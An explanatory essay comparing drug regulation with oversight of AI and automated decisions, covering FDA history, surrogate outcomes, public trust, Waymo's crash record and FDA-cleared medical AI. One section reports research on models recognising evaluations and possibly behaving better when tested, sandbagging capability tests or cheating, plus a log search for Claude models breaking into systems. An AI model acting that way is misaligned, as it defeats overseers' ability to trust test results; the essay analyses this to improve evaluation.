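At first, American law required almost none of this. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines. It also made companies list certain ingredients, such as alcohol and opium, on the label, but they could still sell a medicine without testing it.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour but never tested whether the mixture was safe, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling it untested was legal. The government could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

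In 1938, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could still go ahead if the FDA did not object in time, so individual reviewers were very important. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. While she was waiting, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, including a small number in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

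In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA explicitly approved it. This was a slightly odd response to thalidomide, because the drug worked well as a sedative and the old law had kept it off the American market. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been campaigning against overpriced and useless drugs, and the disaster gave him the votes he needed.

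The FDA then had to review the drugs it had allowed since 1938 on the basis of safety alone. It looked at about 3,400 products and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of these for decades, so their experience had not been enough to reveal that the drugs didn't work.

According to AI Now, the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Medicines are credence goods, so patients can't easily distinguish one company's evidence from a competitor's advertising. Without regulation, this makes an honest trial a bad investment, since the company has to pay for it and may find out that its drug is useless. Regulation changes this by requiring every company to produce good evidence before it can sell a drug.

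Kapczynski's claim seems broadly right, with two qualifications. First, British researchers had used a controlled trial to test a tuberculosis drug in the 1940s, so regulators did not invent the method. Second, the rules mainly produce evidence about whether a drug works. A company doesn't have to explain the mechanism, which is why psychiatrists could keep prescribing lithium, one of London's examples, without knowing how it works.

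### Approval on an early sign

An approved drug may not yet have been through a trial that measured what patients care about. A woman takes a blood pressure tablet because she doesn't want a stroke, but a trial that measured strokes would need thousands of people and several years, while a company can measure blood pressure in a few weeks. Blood pressure is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the result that matters. It is a good surrogate because many long trials have shown that people who lower their blood pressure have fewer strokes.

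Relying on other surrogates has been disastrous. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that made their heartbeats more regular. When researchers later compared two of the drugs with a dummy tablet, patients taking the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking the dummy.

The FDA allows accelerated approval based on surrogates for serious diseases, on condition that the company runs further trials to confirm the benefit. Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs. A trial might show that tumours shrank, for example, before anybody knows whether patients live longer. Taking such a drug can be a sensible gamble for someone who will die without treatment, provided they know that the benefit is unconfirmed.

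Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025, the FDA had given 33 of them full approval for their original use. Another 11 had been withdrawn, and the other eight had not yet received full approval. The FDA had taken safety action on 36 of the 52 (69%), usually by adding a warning to the label.

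That figure can't be compared directly with an earlier, lower one for new medicines in general. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third (71) had a safety problem after approval, typically a little over four years later. But the study counted only withdrawals, public safety alerts and boxed warnings, which are the most serious kind on a label. By that stricter definition, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23%) had a problem. Researchers had also followed most of the cancer drugs for less time, so the two studies can't show which group was safer.

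*Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* cites a study of 382 drugs. Those that went through the FDA's faster routes averaged 0.94 safety changes to the label per year, compared with 0.68 for the rest. Faster approval seems to leave more safety problems undiscovered until patients take the drugs, though drugs for serious diseases may also be more dangerous to begin with.

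Whether a third is alarming depends on what happened to the drugs. Only three of the 222 medicines Downing and colleagues studied left the market for safety reasons. In most cases the FDA told doctors about a risk they could then try to avoid, as it should when harms are found late. A drug with no new warnings isn't necessarily safer than one with them. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose follow-up trials had to include safety analyses, but only 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for these analyses because it was already worried about those drugs, but people probably also found more harm because they were looking for it.

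### What patients think approval means

Many Americans think FDA approval guarantees far more than it does. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, doctors who studied how to explain medical evidence, questioned 2,944 adults for a trial they published in 2011. *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) reports that 39% thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

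The trial tested whether a few words of explanation or advice could help people choose between drugs. One choice was between a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks and one that had only been shown to lower cholesterol. The other was between a heartburn drug that the FDA had just approved and one it had approved eight years earlier. Schwartz and Woloshin randomly assigned people to three groups. The first got no explanation. The second read that improvements in surrogates, such as cholesterol, don't always translate into real benefits, or that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe. The third also got direct advice, such as to ask for a drug with a longer track record. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) gives the results.

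| Schwartz and Woloshin's trial | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Would ask for it even if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Said the older heartburn drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |

These are large effects for explanations that, according to Henry, were only 23 and 37 words long. Adding advice made little or no difference, which suggests that people mostly needed the facts. But the choices were hypothetical, and patients might find it harder to ask a doctor for a different drug in person. Almost half the people who read the explanation about new drugs still didn't choose the older drug.

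These misunderstandings can affect what people buy. Medical Xpress notes that sales of the cholesterol drugs Zetia and Vytorin had reached $1.8 billion in 2007 before a study found no clinical benefit. A much larger trial later found that adding Zetia's ingredient to a standard drug did prevent a small number of heart attacks and strokes. Taking these drugs in 2007 may have been reasonable, but many patients probably didn't know that the clinical benefit was unproven.

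A patient can have good reasons to trust a medicine and still be wrong about what those reasons are. The checks on the woman's tablet work just as well if she thinks the FDA approves only very good drugs. But her mistake matters when she has to act herself. She might insist on a new drug she has seen advertised. She might also ignore a worrying symptom because she assumes an approved tablet couldn't have caused it, in which case her doctor may never hear about the symptom and the FDA won't get a report.

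### Losing confidence in the regulator

Americans have become less confident in the FDA. The share who were confident that it gave the public trustworthy health information fell from 73% in September 2024 to 59% in August 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). The share who were very confident fell from 23% to 11%. Confidence in people's own doctors and nurses hardly changed, moving from 88% to 87%.

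Those questions were about public health information, which includes arguments over vaccines. When asked specifically about medicines, only 46% of adults in KFF's *As COVID-19 Divisions, Attacks, and Misinformation Take Their Toll* (2025) had at least some confidence that federal health agencies could ensure that prescription drugs are safe and effective. In April 2026, KFF found that 36% had confidence in the FDA's independence from outside interests, and 21% trusted drug companies to act in the public's interest. There is some basis for worrying about the FDA's independence, because drug companies' fees help to pay for its reviews. AI Now warns that this could give the industry leverage over the agency.

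Many people take medicines without much confidence in the agencies that are supposed to make sure the drugs are safe and work. KFF's *Public Views on Prescription Drug Costs* (2026) reports that two-thirds of American adults take a prescription medicine and 31% take at least four. Even if everyone who takes no medicine were among the 54% who lacked confidence, about one adult in five would be taking a medicine without it. They resemble Baier's customers, who no longer trust the shop but still have to eat. Many of them probably trust their doctor instead, although the doctor hasn't tested the drug either and depends heavily on the FDA's work.

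Confidence in the FDA can fall even if the agency hasn't become worse at its job. KFF found that between 2023 and 2025, Democrats' trust in the FDA's information about vaccines fell by nearly 20 percentage points, while Republicans' trust rose by about ten. Both groups were judging the same agency, so many people were presumably reacting to who was running it. They had some reason to, because new leaders can change what evidence the agency accepts. People also seem to distinguish the leaders from the staff. In an Annenberg survey from February 2026, 67% were confident in career scientists at the health agencies and 43% in the agencies' leaders.

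The public also doesn't seem to want weaker rules. In a POLITICO poll, 52% of people wanted the government to slow down approvals to ensure proper testing, while 33% preferred earlier access with less thorough safety testing. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Opinion, the FDA and Public Health* (2026), an article from a consumer group that campaigns for stricter testing, reports both this poll and the Annenberg results.

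A regulator can lose trust that it still deserves. If a drug has done well in large trials and 20 years of use, a change of leadership at the FDA doesn't weaken that evidence. The change could affect factory inspections, or how quickly the agency follows up reports of side effects, so even patients taking an established drug aren't completely protected. New drugs are more exposed to such a change, because their approval depends on the judgement of the people now in charge.

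Patients can also trust a medicine that is unsafe. Vioxx's sales had reached $2.4 billion by 2003, the year before it was withdrawn for safety reasons. We can't tell from opinion polls which situation we are in. It would be more useful to know how often inspectors visit factories, how many companies finish the follow-up trials they promised, and how often the FDA's leaders overrule its scientists.

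The woman with high blood pressure can reasonably keep taking a tablet with a long record, even if she thinks the FDA is getting worse. If her doctor suggests switching to one that came out last month, she should ask whether anyone has shown that it prevents strokes, and what is wrong with the old one.

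## How do automated decisions differ from medicines and other regulated products?

The tablet that the woman takes for high blood pressure will contain the same compound in ten years, so the old trials will still apply to it. The man with the tax return has less evidence to rely on, because even if accountants had tested his chatbot thoroughly last year, the provider may have changed it several times since.

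### Systems that change after testing

Suppose accountants check 3,000 of the chatbot's answers in January and find no errors, and the provider releases a new version in March. The new version is probably better overall, but an update that improves most answers can still make some correct ones wrong. Strictly speaking, the January test is evidence only about the January version.

Retesting can be much cheaper than the first test. The provider can put the same 3,000 questions to the new version and ask the accountants to mark only the answers that have changed. If 60 have changed, marking them at $50 each costs $3,000, compared with $150,000 for the full set. But once a provider has used a set of questions to improve its model, a good score on them is weaker evidence of how well the model will answer other questions, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

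A regulator could require a retest before every update, or make the provider keep the tested version available. Either rule would remove much of the difference (medical regulators already have rules for updates). But even an unchanged model will start giving wrong answers if the government changes the home-office rules in April. Engineers call this drift, which happens when the cases a system receives, or the facts behind them, come to differ from those its developers used to train and test it. Antibiotics similarly stop working as bacteria become resistant, although the tablets stay the same. Regulation can make somebody responsible for monitoring drift, although it cannot prevent it.

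This difference may grow. Marchal and colleagues expect future AI agents to keep learning from their interactions after release and to adapt to each user over long periods. Two people with the same chatbot could then be using rather different systems, and a test of one copy would be weaker evidence about the other. Providers could perhaps limit what the system learns in use, so that it can store details about a customer's business but not change what it has learned about tax law.

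### Questions that nobody planned for

When a doctor prescribes a drug for a use that the FDA has not approved, she at least has to decide whether the evidence supports that use. A general-purpose chatbot has no list of approved uses. A person can ask it about his tax return and then about a rash on his arm, and no professional reviews the answers before he gets them.

The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA's approach carries over best to specific applications, where a tester can say what a good result is. For the general models underneath those applications, it says that identifying all the harms in advance may be an intractable problem.

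Nobody can list every kind of question people ask an AI, and this may be a bigger obstacle to checking its answers than cost. Users invent new kinds of question every day and combine old ones, as someone running two businesses from a rented home might. If there were only 1,000 kinds, checking 3,000 answers of each kind at $50 an answer would cost $150 million, a large sum but one the largest AI companies could afford.

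A regulator could instead approve narrower products, such as a tax assistant for self-employed people that refuses to discuss anything else. Such a product would be quite like a drug with a label. The company selling it would probably build it on another company's general model, so AI Now wants the developers of general models to document them, including the training data, as a minimum. But the man would still have the general chatbot on his phone, and he would probably keep using it. A government would have to ban general-purpose systems to remove the difference altogether, and people would lose most of what makes those systems useful.

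### Helping one person in a hundred

A good drug may do nothing for most of the people who take it. Doctors measure this with the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take a drug for one of them to avoid a bad outcome. It equals one divided by the difference between the risk without the drug and the risk with it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 4% of people like the woman would have a stroke in the next five years without the tablet, and 3% would have one with it. The difference is one percentage point, so the number needed to treat is 100. Of 100 people who take the tablet for five years, 96 would not have had a stroke anyway, three have one despite the tablet, and one avoids a stroke, though nobody can tell which person that was. The tablet may still be well worth approving if it is cheap and its side effects are mild. It does more good for people at higher risk.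 If it cut their risk from 20% to 15%, the number needed to treat would be 20.

The chatbot does very well by this standard. If self-employed people get the home-office question right 90% of the time on their own and 98% of the time with the chatbot, about 13 people have to use it for one extra person to get the right answer, though a right answer about tax matters much less than avoiding a stroke. But few people judge answers this way. The woman's doctor offers her better odds, so if she has a stroke anyway, that doesn't mean anything was wrong with the tablet. The chatbot told the man that he could deduct the cost, so if he can't, the answer was a mistake, however many other people it helped.

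Suppose, for example, that a fifth of the applicants whose credit scores fall below a bank's cut-off would fail to repay. The bank may have sound commercial reasons to refuse all of them, but it then refuses five people for each bad loan it avoids, and four of the five would have repaid. Comparing this five with the 100 patients for the tablet would misleadingly favour the bank. Each of the 99 patients who got nothing from the tablet had a chance of benefiting when they took it, whereas the four good borrowers never stood to gain from being refused.

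Regulation could narrow this gap. AI Now complains that AI policy has focused more on harm than on whether the products work, while the FDA considers both together. A regulator could require a provider to show how much better people do with its system than without it, and to give users the odds along with the answer. Those odds would still describe a group and could not establish what is true of one person, so an applicant like OQ can reasonably ask the bank to look at her own circumstances before it refuses her.

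### Whose benefit?

A patient takes a tablet for her own good. The manufacturer wants her money, but she can stop taking the tablet if it makes her feel ill. Someone who applies for a state benefit can't stop the agency from using its software, which may be there mainly to save the agency money. AI Now stresses that the organisation that buys an AI system is often far more powerful than the people it uses the system on.

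If an agency handled 100,000 claims a year, each worth $5,000, and its automated system wrongly refused 2% of them, 2,000 people would lose a total of $10 million. If one in ten of them appealed and won, the agency would pay them $1 million and keep the other $9 million, which would look like savings in its accounts. Even honest staff may feel no urgency about finding such errors, and some public-sector scandals have begun with incentives like these.

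Medicine has a few cases of this kind too. A hospital sometimes treats a psychiatric patient against his will, perhaps partly to protect other people. Few people would think the regulator's approval of the drug is enough to justify this, and many countries give him a legal right to an independent review of the decision. He seems a better comparison for people subject to automated decisions than the woman with her tablet.

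A government could make the agency pay compensation for every wrong refusal, which would give the agency a reason to look for wrong refusals. It could also require tests to count claimants' losses from errors as well as the agency's. These measures would bring the agency's interests closer to those of claimants, but the agency would still be spending its own budget on other people's needs.

### Errors that leave no symptom

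A patient who gets a rash after starting a new drug can tell her doctor. Someone whose claim was wrongly refused by an automated system may suspect an error, but she has no comparable symptom to report, because her letter looks just like the letters sent to people whose claims were rightly refused.

The organisation often can't see the error either. A bank finds out when a borrower doesn't repay, but it never learns that someone it refused would have repaid. Its records could therefore show very few bad loans while it turned away thousands of good customers. Drugs can also cause harm that nobody notices, as Vioxx did for years, but a randomised trial can reveal it. A bank could similarly lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This would cost money, so banks probably won't do it often unless a regulator requires it. For benefit claims, experienced staff could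 re-examine a random sample of refusals without seeing what the system had decided.

Even someone who finds an error may have trouble proving that the system caused their loss. AI Now notes that drug companies remain liable for harm after a drug goes on sale, but that liability and causation are hard to establish for AI systems.

Errors also matter more when many institutions share them. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors were independent, all five would refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all relied on the same score, all five would refuse one in ten. Testing any one lender would not reveal this difference, because its accuracy would be the same in both cases. Real lenders probably fall somewhere in between, since they look at many of the same facts even when they use different software.

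A bad ingredient can spread through the drug supply in a similar way, as the contaminated valsartan did. Drug companies could trace their ingredient to the factory, but AI Now warns that tracing is difficult with AI systems, whose parts come from many sources, so two lenders might not know that their products run on the same underlying model. It suggests that regulators of general models could learn from financial regulation, which has long dealt with the risk of many firms failing together. A public register of components would help with tracing. Lenders could also be required to offer a second assessment that does not use the shared score, which would matter a great deal to someone every lender had turned down.

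### When a model can recognise a test

A drug acts the same way in the blood whether or not patients and doctors know they are in a trial. Advanced language models, however, can often recognise a test, so they may behave differently during one than in ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of runs in one test the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. The model may have considered this without believing it or acting on it.

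*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the area under the curve, the same measure used for the face classifier, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the models' internal activity.

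A model that detects it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that it may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it treats the situation as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. It may also deliberately do poorly on a test of its abilities, or exploit the test setting to cheat.

The rule of three is much less reliable if a model can recognise tests, because the tests may no longer be a fair sample of real use. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 tests, but it recognised 2,700 of them and would have behaved well in those however it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 300 are evidence about real use, so the highest plausible rate of harmful behaviour is 1% rather than 0.1%. If it recognised every test, clean results would put no limit on the rate, however many tests there were. Testers can't simply discard the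 tests that the model recognised, because it may recognise a test without writing that it has.

The 96% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects it is being tested in real use. If it suspected this just as often in real use, and acted on the suspicion in the same way, the tests would still be a fair guide. It also matters how much the suspicion changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats this as a separate question from whether a model can spot a test.

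In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers need to know the direction and size of the effect to judge how far to discount the results.

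Something like this has happened with an ordinary regulated product. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions while the cars were on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

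The same remedy should help with AI. Testers can build tests from records of real use, and regulators can require checks on what the system does after release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how AISI compared its tests with its own staff's everyday use of a coding assistant to see whether models could tell the two apart. Convincing tests may get harder to make as models improve, so regulation can reduce this difference but perhaps not remove it.

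Someone who uses a chatbot for a tax return probably has little to fear from the risk that an AI system will behave worse in use than in testing. There is no obvious reason why a chatbot would give worse tax advice to customers than to testers, and accountants could check a sample of the answers that real customers received. The risk is much more worrying for an AI agent that can move a company's money, because what matters there is how the agent behaves when nothing indicates that it is being checked.

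### Where software has the advantage

Some of the differences make automated systems easier to check than drugs. People have to take a new drug before anyone knows whether it is safe for them, whereas testers can ask a chatbot a million questions without anyone acting on the answers.

They can also do something that is impossible in a drug trial. A patient can't both take a tablet and not take it, so researchers have to compare large groups of different people. With a scoring system, a tester can enter the same application twice, change one fact, and see whether the result changes. If OQ's score had jumped when someone corrected an old address, she would have known exactly what had gone wrong. (Some systems give slightly different answers each time, so the tester may have to repeat this quite a few times.)

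Providers can also keep a record of every decision and search those records later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. The company searched about 141,000 records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. It later realised that the search had left out some records, and found a fourth case among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four cases and no others as serious. Having Claude review Claude is a little uncomfortable, though it did find all the known cases again.

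Automated decisions can be recorded and reviewed one by one, whereas no drug regulator can look back over 481 million doses to see what each one did. But a record of a decision doesn't show its consequences. The bank's files would show that it refused OQ a loan, not whether she would have repaid it. The provider also usually holds the records, so outsiders have to rely on it to search them and publish what it finds.

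Faults in automated systems are also quicker to fix than faults in medicines. A drug company that recalls a tablet has to recover it from homes across the country, while a provider can replace a model for everyone overnight. The provider can introduce a new fault just as quickly, so fast updates are safest when it tries them on a small share of users first.

### Aircraft and kettles

Most people trust aeroplanes and electrical goods without understanding how they work, but engineers do understand them. This distinguishes them from automated decision systems, although they may seem a more natural comparison for a machine than a medicine is.

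A kettle can hurt someone in a handful of ways, such as an electric shock or a fire, and engineers know what causes each. A laboratory can apply a much higher voltage than the kettle would receive in a kitchen and see whether the insulation holds. If it does, the laboratory can be fairly sure that it will also hold at lower voltages and in other kettles of the same design. Regulators similarly require an aircraft wing to withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service.

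Nobody knows how to give a chatbot a margin like that. There is no accepted measure by which one tax question is one and a half times as hard as another, and a model that answers a hard question correctly may still get an easy one wrong. A regulator can't remove this difference by requiring a margin, because the science needed to provide one does not exist yet.

Understanding a machine does not guarantee that it is safe. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after regulators had certified the design. But investigators found that a faulty sensor had led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, so regulators knew which other aircraft were in danger and what Boeing had to change. When a large language model makes a mistake, its provider often can't identify the cause as precisely.

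Medicines are therefore still the closer comparison. For both drugs and AI systems, the best evidence is usually what happened to the people who used them.

### Waymo's record

Driverless cars fall between the two. Engineers understand the brakes well, but the system that decides when to use them learned much of its behaviour from data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has some of the best outcome data on any automated product.

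*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, conducted an independent study, which it summarises in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | More than 270 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
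| Crashes counted | Those that injured someone | Those serious enough to report to the police |
| Compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The figures differ partly because they count different crashes, but they all show lower crash rates than human drivers have. The IIHS figure is based on only 64 crashes, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Chance could have changed that rate considerably, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

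There are other reasons for caution. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes that the human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so the cars may not compare as well with a careful driver. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing, its cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the comparison was possible only because Waymo chose to publish its mileage. A regulator could fix that by adding one line to a form. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by earlier versions.

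The record also contains little evidence about freeways. The IIHS study didn't cover them, and Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025. In May 2026, after its cars had entered construction zones, Waymo paused freeway rides and made changes, then gradually resumed the rides from late July. It also recalled almost 3,900 cars over the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, but its taxis kept running on city streets.

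A low average crash rate on city streets is weak evidence about what a driverless car will do when it meets workers on a freeway. Waymo said that the incidents in the construction closure had caused no collisions or injuries, so a critic might accuse the regulator of punishing a company with an excellent record. *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from GHSA, the association of state highway safety officials, objects that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting a terrible human record. That is a good argument against banning the cars altogether. The regulator, however, had seen the same fault return after Waymo tried to fix it, and its response was much like limiting a drug to the uses for which there is good evidence.

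Someone in San Francisco therefore has reasonable grounds for choosing a Waymo over an ordinary taxi. Few other automated decisions have evidence this good. Waymo's evidence is good largely because crashes are hard to miss and the police already keep records of human drivers' crashes. A benefits agency that wanted comparable evidence would have to review its refusals to find out which were wrong, and then find out how often its staff used to make the same mistakes.

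## What has happened where AI is already regulated as a medical product?

The FDA has been deciding for years which medical AI products can be sold in the United States. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) puts the number of authorised products at over 1,250 in July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024. About three-quarters of them are for radiology, such as software that measures tumours on scans. Very few went through anything like a drug trial, because the law treats them as medical devices, a category that also includes bandages and artificial hips.

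### The routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely decides how much evidence a company needs.

| Route | Which products | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | New drugs | That the drug is safe and works, from well-controlled trials |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices (Class III) | That the device is safe and works, from strong clinical evidence |
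| De Novo | Low- and moderate-risk devices with nothing similar on the market | That the device is reasonably safe and effective under rules the FDA sets for the new type |
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices (Class II) | That the device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, often without a clinical trial |

Premarket approval is the closest to what a drug goes through. The 510(k) route instead requires a new device to have the same intended use as an older one, called its predicate. The new device must also either use the same technology or be as safe and effective as the predicate without raising different questions about safety.

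Makers of generic drugs can also skip the large trials, but they have to copy the active ingredient of a drug that has already passed them. A device's predicate, the older device it is compared with, may never have passed a trial, because it may itself have reached the market by resembling a still older device. This chain can go back to before 1976, when Congress first gave the FDA the power to review devices before they are sold.

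In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) reports that the FDA cleared 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices (96%) through 510(k). Only 16, or about 1%, were in the highest risk class, compared with about 22% of all devices that needed the FDA's permission between 2016 and 2024. One of Kim's examples is WRDensity, an AI product for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020. Its chain of predicates goes back to at least 1991 and includes several products without AI.

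Kim argues that equivalence means very little for AI. Two neural networks with the same design may behave differently, whereas metal clamps with the same shape will grip in much the same way. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly retrained a language model, changing only the random starting numbers in its final layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

That is a strong argument for testing every model. But Kim goes too far in describing 510(k) as a route with no testing. The FDA can ask for performance data, and many companies supply some. The weakness is that the FDA checks whether a product is as good as an older one, which may not show how much either helps patients.

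### Thin evidence

Outsiders often can't tell how well a company tested its product. Kim cites a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, who found that more than half of the validation studies behind AI authorisations did not report their sample size. Fewer than 2% of authorisations came with a published scientific study. Another 2024 review found that companies had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3% of authorised AI devices.

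These figures don't prove that the testing was poor, because a company may have given the FDA more evidence than it made public. But a hospital choosing between two products can't use evidence it hasn't seen. Without the sample size, outsiders can't tell whether a result with no errors came from 30 scans or 3,000. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 10% for 30 scans and 0.1% for 3,000.

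The source of the scans also matters. Kim describes a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which did worse on data from outside the collections their developers had used. The drop was often small, but a few systems lost more than 20% of their accuracy.

Recalls are another rough guide to how often these devices have faults. In 2025, Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A software recall may only require the company to send out a correction, so it is often less serious than withdrawing a drug. Still, more testing before sale might have caught faults that appeared so early. The share of devices with faults is probably higher than the 6% recalled, because someone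 has to notice a fault before the company can recall the device.

### Permission to change

Tests of an AI product become less informative once the product is updated. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes its future updates when it first applies. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a new review. A drug company cannot get similar advance permission to alter its molecule. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in 2022.

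Sandalow and colleagues list three parts that a plan must have. A company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans might first describe the change, such as retraining the model every six months on scans from new hospitals. It would then set out a protocol, such as testing each version on 2,000 scans not used in training and releasing it only if it missed no more strokes than the previous version. Finally, it would assess what could go wrong and explain how it would respond. The updates must stay within the product's approved use and keep it at least as safe and effective as before.

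Kim doubts that this suits AI, because a tiny change in training can have large and unexpected effects. But the protocol in my example tests the finished model, so it would catch a bad version whatever the cause. Kim makes a better objection, that the FDA encourages validation without setting firm standards for it. A plan that let the company test on 50 easy scans would provide little protection.

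The FDA also tried judging the company instead of the product. In its Pre-Cert pilot, it chose nine companies it considered excellent in areas such as quality, patient safety and cybersecurity, and explored a faster route for their software. Some senators objected that the agency had no legal authority to do this. When the pilot ended in 2022, the FDA conceded that it would need new powers.

### Selling first and watching afterwards

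These policies are part of a wider shift from testing before sale to post-market surveillance, which means collecting evidence about a product's harms once people are using it. One of the FDA's two main reasons is that software needs frequent corrections, and fully reviewing each one would delay them. The other is that the agency considers it a safety problem when patients can't get a treatment that might save their lives, so it will sometimes accept more uncertainty about the risks.

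An invented example shows why this is a serious argument. Suppose ten new AI tools are ready for sale. Eight would each save 50 lives a year and two would each cause 50 deaths a year, but it takes a two-year trial to find out which are which. Selling all ten immediately saves a net 600 lives during those two years. But if nobody ever identifies the two bad tools, they go on causing a total of 100 deaths a year, which cancels the early gain after another six years. The FDA's approach therefore depends heavily on how good the monitoring is.

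Kim expects monitoring to be poor. Over the past few decades, the FDA has set up several systems to monitor devices, but they have suffered from missing reports, inaccurate data and companies that did not comply. The FDA warns against using its main database of device reports to work out how often a device causes harm. In 2024, government auditors found that the agency was putting resources into a better system, but the FDA told them it had much less money than it expected to need. Sandalow and colleagues add that the FDA lost nearly 15% of its staff between 2023 and September 2025.

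### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure in medical AI involved a product that the FDA had not reviewed. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Doctors have to treat sepsis quickly, so an early warning could save lives.

Epic reported that its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the area under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test on about 38,500 hospital stays, in which the model scored 0.63. About 2,550 of the patients developed sepsis. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed two-thirds of them. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

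The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but staff would have had to look into nearly 7,000 alerts to find them. Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it.

Later research at Michigan found that the model did about as well as guessing when only predictions from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis were counted. The model seems to have relied on signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they had ordered. This would have made it look accurate when tested on old records while giving doctors little new warning.

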